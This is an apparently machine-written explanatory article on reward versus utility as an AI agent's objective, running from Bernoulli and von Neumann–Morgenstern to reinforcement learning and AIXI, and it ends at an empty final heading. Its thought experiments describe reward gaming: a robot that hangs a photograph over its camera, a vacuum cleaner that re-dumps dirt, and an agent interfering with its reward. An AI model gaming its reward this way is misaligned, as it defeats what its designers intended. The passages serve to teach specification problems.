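# Utility functions and reward as the objective of an agent

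## Two things an agent can be said to want

In artificial intelligence, an agent's objective is the quantity it acts to maximize. The two main candidates in the theory are reward, a number the agent receives at each step along with its other inputs, and utility, a score that a function assigns to how the world turns out. The theory of utility comes mainly from economics, while reward belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error from numerical feedback. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, adopted both ideas. The difference matters there because an agent that wants a number to be high and an agent that wants the world to be a certain way may behave alike for a long time, then behave differently once a single new action becomes available.

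### Agents, percepts and models

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The vacuum cleaner senses which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing.

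A percept is what an agent receives at one step. In reinforcement learning it has two parts, an observation and a reward, and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses the word for that pair. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept, and the agent acts again. The history is the full record of actions and percepts up to time t. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write it as a₁e₁…aₜeₜ in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where a is an action and e is a percept. They make the reward an optional part of the percept to cover agents that receive none as well.

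A history seldom reveals everything about the world. A taxi's cameras do not show what is behind the truck in front. So an agent needs a world-model, an internal account of how the world changes by itself, how actions change it, and what state the world is probably in now. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example. Four squares lie in a row, and only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent starts out equally unsure among the three ordinary squares, moves east, and does not see the goal. It should then give probability 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and the fourth. Because those squares look identical, the agent can only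 get these probabilities by combining the latest observation with its earlier beliefs, the action it took and its model of how moves fail. The paper calls such a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state.

### Reward and utility

Because rewards arrive one at a time, an agent that wants reward needs some way of adding them up. The sum is the return. Usually later rewards count for less:

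r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The discounted sum also gives the expected total of undiscounted rewards if the agent's run has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

A reward is an event: it arrives at a certain time, by a certain channel. Nothing of the sort happens with utility. As Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Utility versus Reward function*, puts the difference, an agent can make some states of the world more likely and others less, and so raise its expected utility, but it never "receives" any. A utility function is only a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An agent that is unsure what its actions will bring about can then compare them by expected utility:

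EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the utility of o times its probability given a. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which an agent's preferences must take this form. Utilities need not measure pleasure, although many writers before the twentieth century understood them that way, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts. The agent also need not contain an explicit utility function. Russell and Norvig point out that a vacuum cleaner running on three fixed rules can be perfectly rational in its two-square world without one.

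They also explain why designers should be careful about what they score. If a designer grades the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, a rational machine could clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. Grading it on how many squares are clean at each moment removes that incentive. Similarly, they want the measure of success to apply to states of the environment, never to the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent graded on its own opinion could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

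### What an objective can score

The word "utility" doesn't specify what the function takes as its input, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) provides a notation that makes the options easy to compare. The agent has a function u(h) that assigns a number to every history h, and it picks the action with the highest expected discounted sum of those numbers. The options differ in how u(h) gets its value.

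- (a) The reward number alone. Each percept includes a reward, and u(h) is just the latest one. The rest of the history is useful only as evidence about which actions will bring more reward.
- (b) Any function of the history of actions and percepts. An agent might score 1 when a target observation appears. It might instead score a history more highly the less probable it judged that history to be, which gives it a taste for surprise.
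- (c) The hidden states of the world. The agent uses its model to work out how probable each hidden course of events z is, given the history, and averages a score over them: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) × U(h, z).

Hibbard explains the last of these with his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he hears nothing he believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy and judges that they are, although he does not currently observe a happy dog. He is evaluating his mental model, which he built from observations.

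*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) divides utility functions more finely, into those over actions, observations, states of the environment and the agent's own internal states. The paper's "twitch-bot" has no sensors and cares only about performing a twitch. A paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, has a utility function over states of the environment. Humans seem to be mixtures, valuing both how the world is and how they feel.

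The contrast that matters most for alignment is between the reward number and the hidden state. From here on, a "reward maximizer" is an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects to receive, and a "utility maximizer" is one that chooses actions for the state of the world it expects them to bring about, as represented in its world-model. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which a reward maximizer also has a utility function, its return. Wyeth and Hutter use the broader sense when they take AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000 to maximize expected return, and replace the return with other functions of the history.

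Functions of the history are easy to mistake for either of the other two, and papers label them inconsistently. Wyeth and Hutter call them utility functions, while Armstrong calls them reward functions, which he defines as functions of past actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues also use the term "reward function", but theirs takes the true state of the world as its input. Their agent cannot observe that state, so it averages the reward over its beliefs about the state and, despite the name, plans much as a utility maximizer does. It is therefore safer to classify a function by its inputs than by its name.

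An agent can want things other than its own experiences, even though it evaluates plans in its mind. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (Peter de Blanc, 2009) defends this distinction against an old argument that an agent can only choose between anticipated experiences. According to that argument, the outside world affects an agent's decisions only through what is in its mind, so the thing it evaluates must be a state of its mind. De Blanc replies that the calculation in the agent's mind describes possible futures, and the agent can score any feature of those futures, such as how many people are alive, how many of those people have ice cream, or what the agent itself will experience.

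A commenter on de Blanc's essay made a subtler version of this argument. An agent has only its sense data to go on, so it must reconstruct the world from its percepts before it can apply a utility function over the world. The commenter concluded that every such function is a special case of a function of percepts. This is partly right. In Hibbard's formula, the agent averages over the hidden states, which leaves a number that depends on h. But h contains the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the example below shows why the actions matter.

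Kaelbling and colleagues address a related worry about their own design, that the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the part of the agent that forms beliefs uses a correct model of the world, so its beliefs match the actual probabilities. I think this answer depends mainly on the model being correct. In their setup, the agent chooses its actions but not how evidence changes its beliefs. The answer would not cover an agent that had a faulty model or could edit its own beliefs.

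### The plant and the camera

A robot's job is to keep a plant alive. It receives a reward of 1 when its camera shows green and 0 otherwise. It has two possible actions. If it waters the plant, the plant lives with probability 0.9, and the camera shows green exactly when the plant lives. If it hangs a photograph of a leaf in front of the lens, the camera always shows green, and the neglected plant lives with probability 0.2.

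A robot that maximizes expected reward hangs the photograph, because that brings a reward of 1.0, while watering brings an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the robot instead maximizes a utility function worth 1 if the plant is alive and 0 if it is dead, it waters the plant, because watering has an expected utility of 0.9 and hanging the photograph has 0.2.

| Action | Expected reward (camera shows green) | Expected utility (plant is alive) |
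|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hang the photograph | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The two robots agree about every fact. The reward maximizer knows the photograph is not a leaf, and if it could answer questions honestly, it would put the plant's chances at one in five. Better information about plants or cameras would not change its choice.

The example also answers the commenter. If the utility maximizer waters the plant and sees green, it knows the plant is alive, and the history scores 1. If it waters the plant and doesn't see green, the history scores 0. If it hangs the photograph and sees green, the history scores only 0.2, because the image would have been green whether or not the plant was alive. The two histories with a green image differ only in the robot's record of what it did. A function of the image alone would have to give them the same score, which is why Hibbard insists that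 utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

Other functions of the history lead to different actions. If the function scores 1 whenever green appears, the robot will use the photograph. If it scores 1 when green appears and the robot has hung nothing over the lens, the robot will water, because watering has an expected score of 0.9 and the photograph has 0. We can therefore predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing only that its objective is some function of its history.

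Another of de Blanc's readers offered a human counterpart. Your best friend is dying, and you must choose between two pills. If you choose the first, your friend recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you choose the second, he dies, but you will believe he is well and living far away, and you will enjoy imaginary conversations with him. The reader expected people to choose the pill that saves the friend. Anyone who does so puts the state of the world ahead of their own later experience of it.

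Without the photograph, both robots water the plant. They would also water it if the photograph showed green only 85% of the time, because watering would then produce green more reliably. A long record of consistent watering is therefore compatible with either objective.

The utility maximizer has its own weakness because it depends on its model of the world. Something in the robot's model has to correspond to "the plant is alive", but a robot that learns its model from experience doesn't have that model yet when its designer writes the utility function. Hibbard proposes that the designer supply a description, for instance in words or pictures, for the agent to match against the structures it later learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

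### Where an objective comes from

Both robots' objectives are stipulated. A programmer who writes a planning program can likewise stipulate its objective by putting either expected reward or expected utility into the line that ranks the actions. A trained agent, such as the learning agent that Russell and Norvig describe, instead has one component that chooses actions and another that uses feedback to modify the first. If a taxi shakes up its passengers and gets no tips, the learning component changes the way it drives. That change doesn't settle whether the taxi now wants tips, wants comfortable passengers, or has merely stopped swerving.

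Suppose engineers train the robot on a windowsill with a reward of 1 for every green image, and no photograph is ever within reach. It learns to water the plant. It might have come to value green images or living plants, or it might have picked up a watering habit with no objective behind it, and it would have collected the same rewards in all three cases. According to a comment on the essay *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, the reward signal is part of the world, while a goal is part of the agent's map of the world and "can track pretty much anything". Some alignment researchers later argued that reward shapes a trained system's goals without having to become one of them. The calculation with the plant and the camera doesn't address that claim, because it assumes the robot already has an objective.

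## The utility function in economics, 1738 to 1954

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published the rule of multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up the results, two centuries before anyone proved a theorem to justify it. In that time economists changed their minds about what utilities measure. Bernoulli used them to measure how much good a sum of money would do its owner. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a book in 1944, used them to summarize a person's preferences among gambles. The word "utility" still suggests the older meaning.

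### Bernoulli's gamble

Mathematicians before Bernoulli valued a gamble at its average payout. Bernoulli's objection, in the Latin paper that appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), starts with a poor man who somehow gets a lottery ticket. It will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability, so its average payout is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Since the ticket and the odds are the same for both, the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each of them. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth x that the person already has:

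dy = b × dx / x, which gives y = b × log(x / a)

Here a is the person's starting wealth and b is a constant. To value a gamble, one averages these logarithms instead of the ducats.

The puzzle behind the paper came from Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and doubles the payment for each further throw. Paul's average payout is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + …, an endless sum of halves, and therefore infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. The gamble is now called the St. Petersburg game. Under Bernoulli's rule, it is worth exactly two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing, about three if he owns ten ducats, about four if he owns a hundred and about six if he owns a thousand.

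The rule also explains why people buy insurance. A merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer charges 800 rubles to cover them. The average loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximized his expected wealth would refuse, however rich or poor he was. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

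Bernoulli's word was *emolumentum*, which means advantage or benefit, and his translator rendered it as "utility". It need not refer to a feeling. In one of his examples, a rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, so he values that gain more than a poorer man would. But Bernoulli also quotes a letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who had reached a similar solution ten years earlier, explains that beyond a certain point extra money "causes me no more pleasure".

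For Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarian philosophers who followed him, an outcome has greater utility if it results in more pleasure or happiness (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is hard to see how anyone could measure either. Even if utility also includes knowledge, friendship and health, it is unclear whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

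### Order without quantity

Economists found that for many purposes they did not need to measure the amount of utility. To work out what a shopper will buy, they need only know which of any two baskets of goods she prefers. They can assign any utilities to the baskets as long as a preferred basket gets a higher number. This kind of utility is ordinal, like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. This was the generally accepted view by the time von Neumann and Morgenstern took up the subject in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Its main tool was the indifference curve, a line through all the baskets that a person likes equally well.

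Vilfredo Pareto, an economist closely associated with this change, had noticed that if people could tell when two differences in utility were equal, economists could again assign numbers whose differences were meaningful, not just their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that no reproducible observation reveals such an equality.

Ordinal utilities are not enough to rank gambles, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with two gambles, each with two equally likely prizes. The prizes in the first have utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and those in the second have utilities of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four prizes in the same order, so the new numbers are equally good as ordinal utilities. But the second gamble now averages 5, which ranks it above the first.

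### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern got the missing information from choices among gambles. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that will contain tea or milk, depending on a coin toss. Choosing the coffee suggests that the step up from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea. The person doesn't have to compare the two differences by introspection.

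The general version is about lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)B stands for one that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be lotteries. Modern accounts usually state four axioms, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give them in this form:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. If both, it is indifferent.
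- Transitivity: if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: it finds A at least as good as B if and only if it finds pA + (1 − p)C at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any lottery C and any p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

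The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers coffee to milk, tea to coffee and milk to tea would pay a little to trade milk for coffee, a little more to trade the coffee for tea, and more again to get the milk back. Independence is the idea that a possibility shared by two gambles should not affect which one you prefer. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss between tea and milk to a coin toss between coffee and milk, because the two tosses differ only when you don't get milk.

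Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept for a modest gain. Many people who say they would not risk death for $10 at any odds would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU is expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern announced the result in 1944 and published the proof in their second edition in 1947. Their own list of axioms is longer and divides the conditions differently, and none of the axioms is called independence.

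### Building the numbers

The drinks example shows how to assign the numbers. Tea is the best outcome, so we give it a utility of 1, and milk is the worst, so it gets 0. To find the utility of coffee, we offer the person a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that yields tea with probability p and milk otherwise. They will presumably take the lottery at p = 0.99 and the coffee at p = 0.01. By continuity, at some p in between, they don't mind which they get. If that p is 0.7, the utility of coffee is 0.7.

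Now take two lotteries that are hard to compare by eye.

| Lottery | Tea (1) | Coffee (0.7) | Milk (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

The person should narrowly prefer M. Since coffee is exactly as good to this person as a 0.7 chance of tea, the independence axiom lets us replace the coffee in each lottery with that chance. L then gives a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of tea, and M gives a 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.57 chance, with milk otherwise in both cases. Both lotteries now have the same two prizes, so the better one is the one with the higher chance of tea. An outcome's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it.

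The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. We could have given milk 20 and tea 30, which would put coffee at 27, seven tenths of the way from milk to tea. L would then score 25.6 and M 25.7, so M would still rank higher. In general, if U represents an agent's preferences, so does V = cU + d for any positive number c and any number d, and no other function does. Economists say that the utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way.

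We therefore can't say whether tea is "twice as good" as milk, because the ratio of their utilities depends on where we put the zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also warned that their method gave no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Two people may have identical preferences over every lottery even though the outcomes range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

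### A summary of choices

Bernoulli derived advice about gambling from an assumption about what money is worth. The theorem instead starts with the agent's preferences and derives utilities from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw how much this changed the concept, and wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, likewise defined it as the quantity whose mathematical expectation a rational man maximizes.

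Utility in this sense is neither a feeling nor something the person receives. The person may enjoy drinking the tea, but its utility would be the same if they didn't. They might, for example, be choosing drinks for a guest.

The new concept was easy to confuse with the old one because both use a curve that flattens as wealth increases. Bernoulli's curve flattens because each extra ducat does its owner less good, which explains why sensible people turn down fair bets. In the 1944 theory, turning down fair bets is itself what makes a person's curve flatten. Someone who enjoyed every ducat equally but disliked risk would therefore have a straight line for pleasure and a bent one for utility in the theorem's sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added to the confusion by comparing preference to the sensation of heat and by writing of "utilities experienced by one person". In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg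 became the first to explain clearly the peculiar sense in which they had used the term.

Both senses are still in use, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave them separate names. "Decision utility" is the weight an outcome has in a decision, and "experienced utility" is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is, which people can report as it happens or recall afterwards. The two can diverge because people make systematic mistakes when they look back on past episodes, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that these mistakes can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option. Experienced utility is more like reward because someone receives it at a particular time, although a reward signal need not involve any feeling. The utility function of the theorem belongs with decision utility.

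An agent's choices can also fit a utility function that the agent doesn't contain, as with Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. Several philosophers have argued that the theorem proves only that the choices fit such a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences fit other descriptions, including one in which the agent's beliefs break the laws of probability and the agent doesn't maximize expected utility.

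### Savage's states, acts and consequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and suggested treating them as long-run frequencies. That works for roulette, but a mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold has to rely on her own judgment. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 without a full proof.

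Savage's theory has three ingredients. A state is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control, such as rain or no rain. A consequence, or outcome, is what the agent ends up with and cares about. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, is the act that gives "wet" if it rains and "dry, with nothing to carry" if it doesn't. The expected utility of an act f is

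EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

where the sum runs over all states s. Say that the chance of rain is 0.6, and that the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 10 for being dry with nothing to carry and 5 for being dry with an umbrella to carry. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather.

Savage derived the probability P from preferences as well, instead of assuming it. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, they presumably think heads more likely. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms behaves as if it had exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence. It says that an agent's preference between two acts doesn't depend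 on states in which they have the same consequence.

Savage's theory requires a very large set of acts, one for every way of assigning consequences to states, including an act that brings a miserable wet stroll when it isn't raining. Critics have asked what act could bring total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids such acts by attaching both probability and utility to propositions.

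Savage's vocabulary can also mislead readers who come from AI. In his theory, an agent has beliefs about "states" but assigns utility only to consequences. For the robot with the plant, a state might be that the soil contains a pest, and a consequence might be that the plant is alive next month. When AI researchers speak of a utility function over states of the world, they usually mean how things turn out, which Savage would call a consequence.

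### Two objections

Zappia notes in *Rationality under uncertainty* that economists have treated expected utility as the standard account of rational choice since at least the late 1940s. It is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). But Mongin and Baccelli describe regular waves of reappraisal, with verdicts ranging from supportive to dismissive.

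The French economist Maurice Allais argued against the independence axiom in 1953. In a common version of his example, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

It seems reasonable to choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune, and to choose D over C, because D's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower, at 10% rather than 11%. Yet no utility function fits both choices. If x, y and z are the utilities of 500, 100 and 0, then A has a higher expected utility than B only if 0.11y is greater than 0.10x + 0.01z, and D has a higher expected utility than C only if 0.11y is less than that same sum.

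Savage replied that these preferences are irrational. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you pick, so they give you no reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Others have denied that the preferences violate the theory. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 11 has given up a certain hundred million and will regret it, whereas someone who draws ticket 11 under D was always likely to get nothing. If these count as two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

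This second reply is too permissive, because if we may redescribe outcomes as we please, the axioms no longer exclude any preferences. The philosopher John Broome, who raised this worry, proposed that two outcomes count as different only if a difference between them justifies preferring one to the other. That seems right, but it requires us to decide what is worth caring about before we apply the axioms. Lara Buchak takes a third position, that the preferences are rational and expected utility theory is too strict. Her theory adds a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk.

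The objection to completeness is that people often have no preference between two options. Suppose Jane, an electrician, has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut, and prefers neither career to the other. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, adding a $100 bonus to the singing job would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that incomplete preferences might be more realistic, and mentioned that a theory without the axiom would need utilities made up of several numbers instead of one.

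The popular reply is that Jane need not be able to compare every pair of options, as long as the gaps can be filled in without breaking the other axioms. Many utility functions would then fit the preferences she has, some ranking the singer higher and some the astronaut, and nothing in her preferences would make one of them the true one. Economists who define preference as whatever a person would choose get completeness automatically, since Jane would pick something if forced to. But we might learn very little from her choice about what she values. Whether advanced AI systems would have to satisfy these axioms is a separate dispute.

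### What counts as an outcome

The argument over Allais depends on what counts as an outcome, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem places no restriction on that. Its prizes can be bananas, new cars, death or a million dollars of debt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote only of "imagined events". Preferences need not be selfish, and a parent who would die to save a child can satisfy every axiom. The outcomes could equally be sensations or numbers on a screen.

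The theorem applies to both plant-keeping robots, the one that prefers lotteries with a higher chance of a green image and the one that prefers lotteries with a higher chance of a living plant. Each robot can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, ignores possibilities the lotteries share, and has the required points of indifference. Each therefore has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not distinguish between reward maximizers and utility maximizers.

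It might seem that we could get the line back by requiring outcomes to be complete descriptions of the world. That isn't enough, because the camera and its image are part of the world too. With complete descriptions, the two robots' utility functions look like this:

| Outcome | Robot that wants green images | Robot that wants a living plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant alive, image green | 1 | 1 |
| Plant alive, image not green | 0 | 1 |
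| Plant dead, image green | 1 | 0 |
| Plant dead, image not green | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are valid utility functions over the same four worlds, and they lead to the same choices as before. The robots differ in which features of the world affect the score. Someone who wants an agent to care about the plant has to specify that, because rationality doesn't guarantee it. The robot with the photograph is just as rational.

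This also means that the theorem doesn't support choosing utility over reward, or the reverse. Bowling and colleagues apply it to histories of observations and actions, without mentioning hidden states, and it still holds. With a fifth axiom, about how preferences behave when an experience is added to the front of a history, they can also break the resulting utility down into a sum of rewards.

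## Reward in reinforcement learning, and which goals it can express

AI took the idea of reward from the psychology of learning. If an experimenter gives an animal something after it acts, and the animal then acts that way more often, the thing was a reward. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) recalled that reward, or reinforcement, was central to how psychologists explained learning in the early 1950s. A reward in this sense is an event in the animal's life, unlike a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

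### A stimulus as a reward

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds went to McGill University, where he put an electrode into a rat's brain to test whether stimulating a certain area had good effects, bad effects or neither. He gave the rat a brief current whenever it visited one corner of a large box, and the rat kept returning there. The electrode had missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

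Olds described the tests in a 1956 article that Thompson (1999) quotes in the memoir *James Olds*. The experimenters could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. After keeping it without food for 24 hours, they put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They gave it the current when it was halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food. Another rat, with a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter disconnected the lever, the rat pressed it about seven more times and went to sleep.

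Some critics suggested that the electric current to the brain simply forced the animals to move. Olds answered that rats learned mazes to get it, much as hungry rats do for food. Norgren credits Olds and Milner with bringing pleasure into the brain, although they measured behaviour. Food normally both rewards and nourishes a hungry animal, but the rats chose the current even though it only rewarded them.

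### The agent–environment boundary

Reinforcement learning keeps the idea that reward shapes behaviour but assumes nothing about pleasure. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard framework in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next reward and state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

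The agent tries to maximize its expected return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in that state and follows that policy. A value function gives the value of every state.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running the battery flat costs 3 because someone has to rescue the robot. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities open. Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and a period of waiting brings in one, that half of all searches run a high battery low or a low battery flat, and that γ is 0.9. If the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low,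 the values satisfy two equations:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Solving these equations, and the corresponding ones for two other policies, gives the following values.

| Policy | Value with a high battery | Value with a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Always wait | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always search | 8.8 | 6.3 |

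Recharging earns the robot no reward, but it is the best action when the battery is low because it leads to a more valuable state. Someone who saw the robot only at such moments might conclude that recharging was its goal.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment inside a robot's body. Anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, which usually includes motors, joints and sensors. They also treat the computation of reward as external, even when it happens inside the machine or animal, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to set it at will. The agent may still know exactly how its rewards are computed, because the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

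This is a convention for describing a task, and it doesn't physically protect anything. The environment is also what the agent's actions affect. The plant-keeping robot can't decide that its reward is 1, but it can hang a photograph in front of its camera, which under this convention belongs to the environment. A sufficiently capable agent might interfere with its reward more thoroughly.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should get a reward for winning. If it also got rewards for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

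### AIXI

Sutton and Barto's basic framework lets the agent observe the state. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has only its history of actions and percepts, and it starts out without knowing what environment it is in. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter, slightly simplified, it follows the policy π that maximizes

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over every environment ν that a computer program could simulate, and

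V(π, ν) = the expected value of γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

when policy π acts in environment ν. Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, and each γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward at that time. K(ν) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. In words, AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, trusts simpler ones more, and does whatever brings the highest expected return averaged over all of them. As percepts come in, explanations that predicted them badly lose weight. Nobody could build AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate K in general, but it serves as a clean model of an ideal reinforcement learner.

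The reward rₜ is one component of AIXI's percept, so AIXI predicts it just as it predicts the next image from a camera. Suppose AIXI runs the plant-keeping robot. Some of the programs that fit its history produce a reward of 1 when the plant is alive, while others do so when the image is green. Which kind is correct matters to AIXI's choice of actions only because it affects which actions will bring reward. The formula contains no term for the plant or for what the designers intended.

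### The reward hypothesis

Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood well as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. He named this the reward hypothesis. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further in 2021 and claimed that "reward is enough". They meant that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as helping to maximize reward. An agent rewarded for finding food in a forest, for example, would have to learn to see, remember and plan. The reward hypothesis is only about goals, not where abilities come from, and it is precise enough to test once we define what a goal is.

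Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference among lotteries over histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a function u that gives each history a utility. We can then turn u into rewards. Let h be the history so far and let t be the next step, which consists of one observation and one action. Define the reward for that step as the change in utility:

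r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. If the utility starts at 0 and then goes to 2, 1 and 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The intermediate utilities always cancel, so the rewards for a complete history sum to its utility, less the constant for the empty history. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards is maximizing expected utility.

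In this sense the hypothesis is true of every goal that satisfies the four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues describe the result as trivial. But the reward r(t; h) depends on the history h, so working out the latest reward may require knowing everything that has happened since the beginning. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to do that. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

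### Rewards without memory

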